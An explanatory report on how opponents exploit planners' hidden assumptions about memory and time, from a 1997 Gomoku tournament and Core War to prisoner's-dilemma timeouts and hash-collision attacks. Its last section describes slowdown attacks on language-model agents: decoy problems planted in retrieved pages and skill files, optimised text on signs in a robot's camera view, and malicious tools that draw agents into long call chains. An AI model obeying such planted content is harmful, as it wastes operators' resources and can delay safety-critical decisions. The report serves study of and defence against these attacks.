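# How adversaries exploit resource assumptions in game-playing and planning agents

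## What is a hidden resource assumption, and how can an opponent attack it?

A planner is a program that chooses its actions by working out their consequences in a model of the world or of a game. Chess programs are planners, and so are many programs that schedule deliveries or steer warehouse robots. All of them run on limited time and memory. Their designers have to guess at those limits, and often don't write the guesses down. They may assume, for example, that the board will fit in memory or that nothing important will change while the program computes. A resource assumption is an unstated guess of this kind, built into the planner. An opponent can sometimes win by making the guess false, without being any better at the game. A 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin produced an unusually clear example.

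The tournament was the final project of Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence. The game was five-in-a-row, or Gomoku, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and the first to line up five wins. Here the grid had no edges. Students could use any technique, and most wrote programs that searched ahead through possible moves. One entry chose its moves with a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which made varied copies of networks and kept the ones that did well. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), this player evolved to open with a move very far from the centre of play. The rival programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant stone, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

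The story is first-hand, since Miikkulainen is one of the paper's many co-authors, but it is still an anecdote. Lehman and colleagues write that the far move led to "a lot of wins" but don't give a win rate, the number of opponents or the coordinates. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and picked the best from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how common such events are either. A later textbook chapter, *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, in which Miikkulainen describes his own laboratory's history, repeats the episode in one sentence, again without figures, and cites the earlier collection. Both accounts come from him, so the chapter doesn't independently confirm the story. The case is good evidence that an attack of this kind can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often one would succeed.

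### Why the far move worked

The evolved player could reach distant squares because of how it encoded its moves. *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks* (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1995) describes earlier networks for the board game Othello that had 64 output units, one for each square, and played the legal square with the highest output. That scheme can't work on an endless board, because it would need infinitely many units. The 1997 entry instead produced coordinates, using units with an exponential activation function, whose output grows as *e* to the power of the input. An input of 13.8 gives a coordinate of about one million, and 16.1 gives about ten million. A modest change in the network's connections could therefore place the stone enormously farther away, so random variation would have produced such moves easily. The moves were legal because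 a player on an endless board can choose any empty square.

The process that produced the move included no model of why it worked, and the network had no representation of its rivals' memory. The people running the contest worked out the explanation afterwards. The network was bred with SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), and methods like this need only a score. In the Othello experiments the score was the number of games won out of ten, and that sort of score counts a win by crashing a rival the same as a win by placing five stones in a row. The same laboratory also applied SANE to Go. *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, by Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen, describes networks that beat a simple program on a 9×9 board with no built-in knowledge of the game.

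Suppose play begins near (0, 0) and the distant stone lands at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). Many programmers would store the board as a full grid with one memory cell for each square. A student project sheet from the University of British Columbia calls an N×N array of bytes an "intuitive" way to represent a five-in-a-row board, and it is for a board of fixed size. But a grid that stretches from the origin to the distant stone has about 10^12 squares, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. Using two bits per square, enough to record empty, black or white, still requires 250 gigabytes. Computers in a 1997 classroom had memories measured in megabytes. A one-byte grid with 8,000 squares on a side would fill 64 megabytes, so a stone placed much closer than a million squares away could also exhaust the memory.

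An agent can instead store the same position as a list of occupied squares, whose size doesn't depend on how far apart the stones are. After the far move, the list has one or two entries. After twenty moves it has twenty, which take up 180 bytes at nine bytes each (four for each coordinate and one for the colour).

An agent that stores the full grid cannot defend itself by adding memory. The attacker only has to write one more digit in each of the two coordinates to multiply the number of squares by a hundred. If the agent doubles its memory, the side of the largest grid it can hold grows by only about 41%.

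The attacker gives up one stone, which will never form part of a row, and that is a real disadvantage against a program that survives the move. Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens report in *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search* that Japanese professionals had long believed the game on a 15×15 board to be a win for the first player. If something similar is true on an endless board, a first player who opens a million squares away gives that advantage to the opponent.

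### How a planner looks ahead

An ordinary planner is built around a world model, its internal description of states, actions, their effects and the other players. For five-in-a-row, the model includes a stored board, a rule for adding stones, a check for five in a row and some expectation about how the opponent will reply.

The planner uses its world model to build a game tree, in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. The tree grows quickly. On an empty 15×15 board there are 225 first moves and 224 replies to each, which makes 50,400 sequences of two moves, about 11 million of three and about 2.5 billion of four. No program can follow them all to the end of the game, so the planner stops at some search depth, the number of moves ahead that it examines, and estimates the value of the positions it has reached.

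An evaluation function supplies this estimate without further search. A homework sheet from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI, 2003) gives a simple one for tic-tac-toe. It adds two points for every line with two X's and no O, adds one point for every line with one X and no O, and subtracts points for O's lines in the same way. With an X in the centre and an O in a corner, X has three open lines and O has two, so the position scores +1 for X. Like most evaluation functions, this one takes little computation and is only roughly right.

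Finally, the planner carries the estimates back up the tree. In minimax search, it assumes that it will always pick the move with the highest value and that the opponent will always pick the lowest. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the choice. *Homework 1* (2000), which Miikkulainen set at the University of Texas at Austin three years after the contest, shows what a search-based student entry looked like in his classes. Students had to write an alpha-beta player for connect-four on an infinite grid. The player had to search to increasing depths until a time limit approached, then return the best move found so far. The assignment includes an explicit time limit but nothing about memory.

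A far move would have done less damage in connect-four, because pieces drop to the bottom of their column. A distant piece makes the stored board much wider but hardly any taller. At one byte per square, a board of a million columns by twenty rows takes 20 megabytes, while a million by a million takes a terabyte. The rules of the game can therefore determine whether careless storage crashes the program or only wastes memory.

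The 1997 programs were probably vulnerable in how they chose moves to consider, as well as in how they stored the board. On an endless board, the first node of the search tree has infinitely many branches, so a program needs some rule about which squares to consider. A natural rule is to consider every empty square inside the stored rectangle, but after the far move there are a trillion of them. A program that stored only a list of stones but still went through the whole rectangle looking for moves would have stayed within its memory and run out of time. A proper fix has to change how the program stores the board and also limit the moves it considers, for instance to squares near existing stones.

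None of these shortcuts is foolish in itself, because any planner with finite resources has to take some. The economist Herbert Simon built a theory of choice on this fact. Its subject is now called bounded rationality, which means sensible decision-making by agents with limited information and computing power. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a model for organisms of limited computational ability. He observed that theories of choice differ mainly in what they take as given, and that the givens are not themselves objects of rational calculation. The better-known 1955 version of the paper aims for a kind of rationality that fits the capacities organisms have in the environments where they live. The field has since spread well beyond economics, with contributions from psychology, biology and computer science (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*).

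As Simon's remark about environments suggests, whether a shortcut is reasonable depends on the situations the planner will meet. Storing the whole grid works well when stones land close together, as they do whenever both players are trying to make five in a row. But in a contest, the opponent chooses part of the environment and may be able to change something the planner takes as given.

### The three parts of an attack

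Every attack of this kind involves an assumption, a move that makes it false, and a failure that follows. In 1997 the assumption was that the stones would always lie close enough together for a full grid to fit in memory. An opponent placed a stone far from the others, causing a crash that the tournament counted as a loss.

Separating the assumption, the move and the failure is useful because each suggests a different repair. A programmer who looks only at the failure, an "out of memory" error, asks for a bigger machine. One who looks only at the move may ban coordinates above some limit, which works until a player has a good reason to go there. Only a programmer who examines the assumption will find the actual fault, which is that memory use depended on the distance between stones and not on their number. The failure can also be less obvious than a crash. A planner can lose by answering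 too late, or by playing a bad move based on a calculation that no longer applies.

Lehman and colleagues describe two more similar cases, though neither involves an opponent. In one, researchers were evolving repairs for faulty computer programs and limited each candidate's processor time so that none could run forever. The limit relied on the assumption that a program that never finishes keeps using the processor. The evolutionary algorithm produced programs that slept forever, used no processor time, and so never reached the limit.

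The other story concerns simulated soft-bodied robots. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer body cells, on the assumption that small bodies would remain stable. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator's corrective push then sent the creatures gliding along without effort. The researchers closed the loophole by raising the minimum body size, damping contact with the ground and changing how the simulator set its time step.

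In both stories a measuring device failed rather than a planner, so they resemble the 1997 case but aren't further examples of it. They do support the point that blind selection on a score is enough to find a false assumption about resources. An attacker therefore doesn't need to understand the victim, and a designer can't count on the weakness being too obscure for anyone to think of.

Planners make assumptions about several kinds of resource:

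- Memory: the planner's records of the game or the world will fit in the space available.
- Computing time: no input will take much longer to process than the inputs the designer had in mind, a belief that players of Core War, a contest between programs sharing one computer's memory, learned to attack.
- A world that waits: the situation will be the same when the planner finishes computing as it was when the planner began.
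- Depth: nothing important lies beyond the last move the planner examines, an assumption whose failure chess programmers know as the horizon effect.
- Completeness of the model: the opponent will choose only from the moves that the planner's version of the game contains.
- Supplies: the fuel, materials or free routes that a plan needs will still be there when the plan calls for them.

### Telling these attacks from out-computing

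Many programs win simply because they search more positions than their opponents, or search deeper. This is out-computing, and a win of this kind is not evidence of a hidden assumption. When the chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second, while he examined perhaps two.

To keep the two apart, this report uses a test of its own with two conditions, and a win has to meet both:

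1. The attacker needs no more computation than the victim.
2. Correcting the assumption removes the win, with the victim's computation unchanged.

The 1997 case easily meets the first condition if we count only the computation done during play. A network of this type takes the board as input and outputs a move without any search, while its rivals search a game tree. But evolving the network also takes computation. Moriarty and Miikkulainen report that their Othello populations typically needed 24 hours of processor time on a workstation. If the five-in-a-row player needed a similar amount, it may have used more computation in total than the programs it beat.

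But the condition concerns only the resources needed to carry out the attack. A program containing a single fixed instruction, to open at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), would have crashed the same rivals. The hours of evolution were needed only to find the move, and anyone who hears about it can repeat it without that search. The computation needed to find an attack is still worth mentioning when it is large, because such an attack is a smaller practical worry than one that is easy to guess.

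The argument on the second condition is strong, but nobody seems to have run the experiment. If a rival program stored a list of stones instead of a grid and considered only nearby squares, with the same processor, memory and time limit, the far move would take up only a few bytes and would certainly no longer crash it. The evolved network might still win, depending on how well it could play ordinary five-in-a-row after wasting a stone, but neither published account indicates how well it could do that. It would probably lose most of its advantage, since the crashes are the only explanation given for its success.

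The test rules out superior computation but not ordinary bad judgement, as the Othello experiments show. After 2,000 generations, the best networks, still without any search, won 70% of their games against an alpha-beta program that looked three moves ahead. Moriarty and Miikkulainen had deliberately left mobility, the number of moves a player has available, out of that program's evaluation function. The networks learned to keep few pieces and limit the program's moves until it had to give up the corners. Putting mobility back might well stop this with little extra computation, so the case could pass both conditions. It is still not an attack on a resource assumption, because the flaw was in how the program evaluated Othello positions, not in what it assumed about time, memory, depth or supplies. The three-part description excludes such cases because its first part must be a resource.

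Storing the stones in a list instead of a full grid fixes the five-in-a-row program but adds a little computation. With a grid, checking whether a square is empty takes one memory lookup. With a list, the program has to search the entries or maintain an index, and a planner makes that check an enormous number of times. A tournament can avoid this extra work by changing the rules instead. Gomocup, a contest for five-in-a-row programs, announced a memory limit of 350 megabytes for 2023 and fixed the board for one new event at 15×15. On that board, a stone at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) is an illegal move, and a full grid takes 225 bytes.

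## How can one program use up another program's computing time?

In 1997, five-in-a-row programs ran out of memory when an opponent placed a stone far away. An opponent can also use up a program's computing time by making it do more work than its designer planned for. Players of Core War, which the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in 1984, have been doing this to each other's programs for decades. In the game, programs compete inside a simulated computer, and the last one still running wins.

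### Useless processes in Core War

The simulator places the competing programs, called warriors, at random positions in one shared memory, a ring of typically 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. Nothing protects a warrior's cells from its rivals, so one program can write new instructions into another's code.

The warriors take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can also run several processes, so that it executes code from several cells at once. The simulator keeps each warrior's processes in a queue. On the warrior's turn, the process at the front executes one instruction and goes to the back. A warrior with ten processes still gets only one instruction per turn, so each process acts once every ten turns.

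Extra processes are still worth having, because a warrior survives until its last process dies. A process dies when it executes an instruction called DAT, which also fills all the empty cells. An instruction called SPL, short for "split", creates new processes. A warrior that relies on many processes contains the hidden assumption that only its own code will create them.

An opponent can use up a warrior's computing time by writing SPL 0 into its code. Addresses in Core War are relative, so the 0 refers to the cell that holds the instruction. When a process reaches that cell, it continues to the next cell, and a new process starts at the SPL 0. The new process also splits when it reaches the front of the queue, and this repeats for the rest of the game.

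The damage depends on what lies in the cell after the SPL 0. If that cell is empty, each process that moves on executes a DAT and dies, so the victim carries only about two useless processes at a time. If it holds another SPL 0, the processes split again. One process entering a row of five such cells becomes 386 processes on the row after ten passes through the queue. An SPL 0 followed by a jump back to it also works well. The number of trapped processes grows as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and reaches 89 after nine passes.

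If the victim has *k* useful processes and *n* useless ones, only *k*/(*k* + *n*) of its turns do useful work. One useful process among 99 useless ones gets 1% of the turns. The attacker still executes an instruction on every turn, so it works a hundred times faster than the victim and has plenty of time to find and kill the remaining processes.

*My First Corewar Book*, a tutorial for players, analyzes an early warrior of this type, Stefan Strack's Armadillo, which scatters SPL 0 through memory to slow its opponent and then sweeps the memory with DAT. According to the tutorial, Armadillo won 100% of its games against a simple warrior called Wait, while two bombers, Dwarf and Stone, won 25% and tied the rest. These results don't isolate the effect of slowing the opponent, because Armadillo and Dwarf also differ in how much of the memory they attack. Dwarf hits only every fourth cell, so it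 should win about a quarter of its games against any target that stays in a single cell. Armadillo's final sweep covers the whole memory and might have beaten Wait every time without any SPL 0.

The tutorial's ratings are a little more informative. W. Mintardjo's Winter Werewolf drops the SPL-and-jump pair and also sweeps memory with SPL before sweeping it with DAT. *My First Corewar Book* rates its effectiveness "excellent" and Armadillo's "average", even though Winter Werewolf drops its bombs more slowly.

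Slowing an opponent works much better against some warriors than others. Players speak of rock, paper and scissors, and Corewar Docs' *Strategies* explains why the comparison fits:

- Rock is a bomber that scatters DAT through memory. It tends to beat scissors, which are long programs and therefore big targets, and its bombs act as decoys.
- Paper makes copies of itself, each with its own processes. It tends to beat rock, because the loss of a few copies leaves fewer processes in the queue and the surviving copies run faster.
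- Scissors search the memory for an opponent and cover the area with SPL. They tend to beat paper, whose working copies run slower and slower as useless processes fill the queue.

The queue that helps paper recover from a bomber also makes paper vulnerable to scissors. A designer can run a small bomber instead of a program that copies itself, but the bomber is weak against paper.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from April 2025, write and modify warriors for Core War, and kept those that survived best in simulated battles. They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7%.

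Kumar and colleagues then ran the process in rounds, so that each new warrior had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. The warriors did better against human-written opponents they hadn't met in training. Training against up to ten earlier winners, instead of only the latest, produced 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles therefore arise partly because warriors train against too few opponents.

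The most successful warriors in these experiments launched many processes and touched little memory. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of halting every process. If they are right, the protection of having many processes usually outweighed each process's loss of speed. The finding is rough because it averages scores earned against different opponents, which they admit is not strictly justified.

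Core War meets the condition that the attacker needs no more computation than the victim, because the rules give both the same number of instructions. The other condition, that correcting the assumption removes the win, is harder to apply. Protecting each warrior's memory would stop the attack completely, but the game depends on warriors being able to overwrite each other's memory.

### Running an opponent's code on one's own clock

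Most warriors follow fixed routines and don't work out what their opponents will do. In 2013, members of an online forum held a tournament for programs that could predict their opponents' moves. The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. In each match, a program received its opponent's source code and had 10 seconds to choose its move.

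Many entries ran their opponent's source code to see what the opponent would do. This assumes that the opponent's code will finish quickly, because its running time counts against the 10 seconds allowed to the program that runs it.

The organiser anticipated this and chose payoffs to discourage it. A program that crashed or ran out of time received its payoff for cooperating, so failing to answer was never better than defecting. Its opponent received the same payoff as if the program had defected, even if the opponent had caused the failure.

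But the highest total won half a bitcoin, so the points that rivals lost also mattered. If both programs defected, each got 1 point, but if one defected and the other timed out, the defector still got 1 and the other got 0. A commenter pointed this out before the contest, and the organiser replied that with many entries the effect would be small.

An entrant called Quinn exploited the time limit. Quinn's program cooperated with programs that always cooperate, and against all others it slept for 9 seconds and then defected. A rival could run this program once and still answer in time, but running it twice took 18 seconds, so the rival timed out. Quinn reasoned that a rival careful enough to run the program twice would end up defecting anyway, so the delay would lose the rival one point and Quinn none.

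Quinn's program scored 33 in the official run, six points behind the winner. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, Quinn's program had the highest mean, 37.08. The official winner, which ignored its opponents' code and chose at random, averaged 34.95. The reruns are the better guide because chance had a large effect on the single official run. For example, three entries that cooperated with everyone scored 24, 26 and 28 officially, but their means in the reruns were between 26.06 and 26.12.

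The delay can explain very little of Quinn's first place. Quinn's program got 1 point whether a rival timed out or defected, so causing a timeout never raised its score. A timeout could only lower the rival's total, and by at most one point, since each rival met Quinn's program once per tournament. The runner-up in the reruns, with 36.15 points, had defected against every program in the official run, including Quinn's, so it had evidently answered in time and lost nothing. The next program was more than two points behind, so restoring a lost point would not have put it in front.

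The delay may even have lowered Quinn's score. One rival, which ran its opponents twice, timed out against Quinn's program but cooperated with the runner-up, which defected. If that rival had also cooperated with a faster version of Quinn's program, Quinn would have earned more than 1 point from the match. Quinn's program probably succeeded because it defected against nearly everyone, as the runner-up did without any delay. Cooperating with programs that always cooperate may also have helped, because some rivals used that behaviour to decide whether to cooperate.

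A program can defeat the trick with a simple timer. It runs its opponent's code for, say, four seconds, then stops and defects if it has no answer. Several entries already did this. However, the program then also defects against opponents that are slow but not stalling. The organiser could also have closed the gap in the rules by scoring a timeout as a defection, which would have given both programs 1 point.

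### When timers interfere with each other

Timers also caused problems in a follow-up tournament in 2014. Programs now played 100 rounds against each opponent, and the organiser supplied a command that ran a simulation for a limited time and returned nothing if the time ran out. Programs could use this command to simulate programs that also used it.

In a failure that one participant traced, a program called TrollBot simulated a rival playing against MirrorBot, with a limit of 10,000 microseconds. The rival's code then ran MirrorBot against a copy of itself, with the same limit. MirrorBot decides by running its opponent, so that match never finishes. TrollBot's timer started first, so it ran out first, which should have ended the whole simulation without an answer.

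However, the command caught every kind of error, including the signal from another timer, so the rival's timer treated the signal meant for TrollBot's simulation as its own. The rival's code then carried on as if only its inner simulation had failed, and answered "cooperate". TrollBot accepted the answer and defected. A time limit protects a planner only if code running inside the limit cannot intercept the timer's signal. The participant proposed a correction but warned that the outcome could still depend on which of two events came first.

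Some entrants used an opponent's running time to decide how to play. TwoFacedTitBot simulated its opponent against MirrorBot and took a timeout as a sign that the opponent was simulating it too. It cooperated with opponents that timed out and planned to defect against the others in the last round. A slow answer could therefore change a rival's choice without making the rival miss its deadline.

### Inputs that force the worst case

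Quinn's trick worked only on rivals that ran Quinn's code. Attackers can also waste a program's time with ordinary data chosen because the program handles it unusually slowly, which computer scientists call an algorithmic complexity attack. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, described these attacks as a general class and built working examples.

Many common methods are fast on average but much slower in the worst case. A hash table, for example, stores items in numbered compartments and uses a formula, the hash function, to work out which compartment an item belongs in. When items are spread evenly, the program finds any of them after looking at one or two. But an attacker who knows the formula can choose items that all belong in the same compartment. The table then becomes a single long list, and the program has to compare each new item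 with all the earlier ones. Adding 10,000 items takes about 50 million comparisons instead of roughly 10,000.

Crosby and Wallach attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions, by sending it carefully chosen packets. They used less bandwidth than an ordinary dial-up modem provides. After six minutes, Bro was using all of its processor time and dropping as much as 71% of its traffic. The attack required few resources from the sender, who did not need more computing power than Bro.

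A player in a board game usually has less opportunity for an attack like this. The 1997 programs would have benefited from an index of occupied squares, which is often a hash table. An opponent who knew the hash formula could choose squares that collide, but only one per move. After fifty stones, the collisions would add about 1,200 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The attack becomes serious when the opponent can supply thousands of items, or when the program repeats the slow lookup for every position it searches. Researchers have since found inputs that make language models reason far longer than a task needs.

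One fix, called universal hashing, is to choose the hash function at random from a large family when the program starts. An attacker who knows all the code still doesn't know which function is in use, so they can't prepare colliding items. Crosby and Wallach found that universal hashing can run about as fast as common hash functions while being provably secure against the attack.

The programming guide *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* recommends choosing algorithms by their worst case. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, typically takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n* to sort *n* items, but *n*² in the worst case. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps typically and a trillion in the worst case. Some other sorting methods stay close to the smaller number even in the worst case, but they are often somewhat slower than quicksort on ordinary data.

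### Two ways to stop endless simulation

Programs that run each other's code can also waste computing time even if neither was designed to do harm. Suppose two programs both follow the rule "run the opponent and copy its choice". The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever returns a choice.

Theorists study such contests using the concept of program equilibrium, a pair of programs that can read each other's code, where neither player would gain by submitting a different program. In the simplest example that reaches mutual cooperation, each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This takes almost no computing time because each program only compares two texts, but adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

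*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses the ε-grounded FairBot, a sturdier program that Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. The last level cooperates, and every level above it copies that move.

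The average chain has 1/ε levels, so ε = 0.1 gives ten. A larger ε saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. In Oesterheld's version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. A player who always defects against the ε-grounded FairBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3.

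Even short chains can miss a strict deadline. If a contest allows 10 seconds and each level takes two seconds, only five levels fit. With ε = 0.1, about 59% of games would need more than five. Raising ε to 0.6 reduces this to about 1%, but a defector then averages 2.8 points, almost as much as a cooperator gets. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, also lists long running times among the method's weaknesses.

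Oesterheld assumes that every program eventually halts, or that the rules replace a missing answer with a default such as "defect". The ε-grounded FairBot's random choice ends the recursion between two fair programs, but the bot still needs a timer against a program like Quinn's, which sleeps or loops forever when someone runs it.

With more than two players, the method can fail even if every program is honest. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out, a program that simulates two others with probability 1 − ε each starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. At ε = 0.1, the average number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.8 per level, to more than 350 after ten levels. It stops growing only if ε is at least one half.

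The other reply is to prove what the opponent will do without running it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, analyses a program called FairBot_k. It cooperates if it finds a formal proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Two copies cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough, although it might seem that each would search for a proof about the other until both reached the limit and defected. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked what two copies would do got the answer wrong at first.

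The copies cooperate when *k* is large enough, because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let *p* be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". By the program's definition, a short enough proof of *p* would make *p* true, and the proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*" can also prove *p*. Critch showed that this still holds when proof length is limited, as long as *k* is above some threshold, so both programs find a proof of *p* and cooperate.

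The result also holds for programs with different code, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof about the other. An opponent that will defect gains nothing, because there is no valid proof that it will cooperate. Oesterheld showed that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-searching programs also cooperate with each other, so the players don't need to agree on a method beforehand.

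However, *k* limits the length of the proof, not the time needed to find it. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 possible texts of 100 characters, and a proof about a real program would be much longer. A clever search would skip nearly all of them, but the theorem doesn't provide such a search and holds only for "sufficiently large" *k*. A program with 10 seconds to answer would almost certainly have to stop before finding a proof, and defect.

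An opponent can also lengthen the search by padding its code with useless text, because in the general form of Critch's result, the permitted proof length grows with the length of the opponent's code. A fixed limit on proof length would prevent this, but the program would then defect against some opponents that would have cooperated but have long code.

Before the 2013 tournament, one commenter suggested that a program should include a proof of its willingness to cooperate. Checking a proof takes far less time than finding one, so this would move most of the work from the reader to the author. Both players would still have to agree on a proof system and on where in the code to look for the proof.

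## Can a planner built on a language model be made to think for too long?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly the same time. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Chatbots, coding agents and some robots now use them to choose actions. The model stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The number of tokens before the end marker is not fixed in advance. It depends on the input, so anyone who supplies part of the input can influence how long a decision takes.

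Designers let the length of a planner's reasoning vary because hard problems need more steps than easy ones. They implicitly assume that the length reflects the difficulty of the user's task.

The assumption is unreliable even without an attacker. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) found that three models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on a simple Sudoku puzzle but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which most people would find far harder. They suspect that reasoning grows longest on problems with many small steps that the model can check, because a failed check sends it back to an earlier step, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

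### Decoys in retrieved text

Kumar and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack, which they first published in February 2025 and later extended to newer models. Their attacker can't change the model or the user's question. Chatbots and coding agents often fetch web pages, documents or code, and the attacker controls one of these sources. The attacker adds a decoy to that source, a harmless but laborious problem that the model works on before answering the user. An attacker without access to the target model can develop the decoy using a different one.

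The attacker wants the answer to stay the same so that nobody notices the extra reasoning. Model providers often hide the reasoning from users, and when a user has a flat subscription, the application's operator pays for it instead of the user.

The main test covered nine reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7. They answered 200 factual questions from two collections, FreshQA and SQuAD, and 150 problems from MuSR, which require several steps of inference from a long story. Reasoning increased by as much as 13 times on FreshQA, 46 times on SQuAD and 12 times on MuSR, though DeepSeek-R1 at most doubled its reasoning on MuSR.

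These factors make the attack look more variable than it was. The decoy added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on every task. The factor of 46 is so high because o1 normally needs only 160 tokens for a SQuAD question. The extra cost per question is small, so an operator would notice it only over many questions. For example, GPT-5 wrote about 3,000 extra tokens on a FreshQA question, which cost three cents at Kumar and colleagues' price of $10 per million tokens.

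Most answers stayed correct. o1 scored 95% on FreshQA with the decoy and 91% without it, and it scored 100% on SQuAD in both cases. Claude 3.7 had the largest drop, from 80% to 66% on murder mysteries, a difference of seven questions out of fifty. In a smaller test with decoys tailored to each page, GPT-5's reasoning grew about 27-fold and its accuracy stayed at 86%.

Kumar and colleagues also put decoys into files that coding agents read. The agent OpenCode was affected most, writing 12.7 times as much reasoning when the decoy was in a skill file, a set of instructions for a particular kind of job. Claude Code's reasoning grew only 2.8 times, but its other output more than quadrupled. The finished programs still passed all their tests.

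The researchers argue that newer models are more vulnerable, but the trend depends on which models one compares. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 reasoning tokens, against 1,710 for Claude 3.7. GPT-5 wrote 3,610, against 2,180 for o3-mini, but o1, which is older than both, wrote 7,150.

The attack easily meets the condition that the attacker needs no more computation than the victim, because the attacker prepares a page once and every application that reads it has to do the extra computation.

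### Signs in front of a robot's camera

Robots can take in an attacker's text through their cameras. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, studied robots guided by vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In their study, the attacker places readable text in the camera's view, on a sign, a poster or a screen. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals or instructions and can observe only the robot's behavior and response time.

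The researchers selected promising sentences, optimised them automatically against one model, Gemma3, and then tested the four best texts on road photographs. They told the models to act as a driving assistant and give a decision in one sentence. The table shows the response time with the added text divided by the response time without it.

| Text and test | Kimi-VL | Qwen3-VL | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
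| Unrelated text, 100 images | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Plain request for step-by-step reasoning, 100 images | 1.32 | 1.36 | 3.52 |
| Best sentence before optimisation, 100 images | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.23 |
| One optimised text, 100 images | 4.54 | 3.52 | 16.75 |
| Four optimised texts, 3,000 images | 1.15–2.24 | 1.81–3.11 | 2.25–6.96 |
| Printed sign, live camera | 4.74 | 2.06 | 2.03 |

The unrelated text made almost no difference, so the slowdown came from the text's meaning rather than the extra words. The results on 3,000 images are a better guide than those on 100. The text that slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.54 on the smaller set slowed it by only 2.24 on the larger one, although Han and colleagues also averaged the two sets differently. Gemma3's results are the least informative about an unfamiliar robot, because the researchers had optimised the texts against that model.

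The researchers added the text to the photographs digitally for every row of the table except the last, which comes from a physical test. They ran that test in an office, with a camera on a small robotic vehicle and a printed sign about 1.9 metres away. Nothing in the scene moved, and they repeated each measurement three times. This shows that a printed sign can work, but not how often it would work at other distances or in other light.

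Nobody measured what the delay did to a robot's task. The vehicle had no task to complete, and Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it slowed the model, whether or not the driving decision changed. In one example, the model took 8.2 seconds with unrelated text and 47.7 seconds with the optimised text. A car at 50 km/h travels about 114 metres in 8.2 seconds, so this model would have been too slow to decide when to brake even without an attack. The harm from a delay depends on what changes while the robot waits, which the next section covers.

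Han and colleagues also placed four of the *OverThink* decoys in the images. These slowed Gemma3 by factors of 2.4 to 3.8 but changed the response times of Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL by at most 12%, so a decoy that works in a web page may fail on a sign.

### Long chains of tool calls

Capping the length of each response limits these attacks. But an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly calls tools such as search engines or databases, produces many responses for a single task. If each response can contain 16,384 tokens, six can contain 98,304 in total.

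Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied an attacker who runs one of the agent's tools. The agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason. The tool's replies lead the agent to call it repeatedly, writing a long text each time, until the tool returns the correct result.

The researchers tested six models on 464 queries. Depending on the model, the average query took 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens under attack, compared with 87 to 1,298 with a benign tool. Output grew by a factor of 66 to 658, and the increase was again largest for the model that normally wrote least. In 76% to 96% of attacked runs, the model followed the long chain and completed the task, while the completion rate with benign tools was 84% to 100%. Users would therefore notice some failures, but most tasks would appear to go normally.

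The attack also slowed work for other users. An ordinary job running on the same machines as the attacked agents lost about half its speed on average.

Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to improve the tool's messages. Without it, messages they wrote by hand still produced 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per query, although fewer runs succeeded. They ran all the tests in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool, so the figures may not carry over to commercial agents.

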